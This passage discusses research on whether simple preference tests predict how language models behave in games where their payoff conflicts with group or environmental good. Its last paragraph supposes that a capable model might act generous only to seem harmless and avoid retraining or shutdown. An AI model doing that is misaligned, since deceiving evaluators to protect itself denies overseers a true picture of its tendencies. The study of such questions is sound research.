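It is also doubtful whether such tests predict what models do when their goals conflict. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) proposes comparing how altruistic models say they are with what they choose when they must pick one of two options. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared simple tests of preference with longer games. They gave models 24 characters, such as someone concerned about the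 environment, and put each through 15 standard tests. The models also played three games in which their own payoff could conflict with the good of the group or the environment.

The preferences the models showed in the tests did not consistently predict how they played the games. How they played one game better predicted how they played the others. Abels and colleagues allowed for bad planning and some randomness in the models' choices, because a model that looks selfish may only have failed to think ahead, and one that cooperates may only expect something in return. The models therefore seem to have some stable tendencies, but a few questions about sharing money do not reliably reveal them.

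Einwiller's and Zhang's models couldn't take money from the recipient, an option that made a big difference to how List's dictators behaved. They were also not at the top of any power ordering, because their developers could retrain them or switch them off, even though the recipient could do nothing to them. The risk of being retrained or switched off probably doesn't explain why a small model like Llama-3.1-8B shares its money. But a much more capable model might share only to seem harmless, and its answers would look just as generous.
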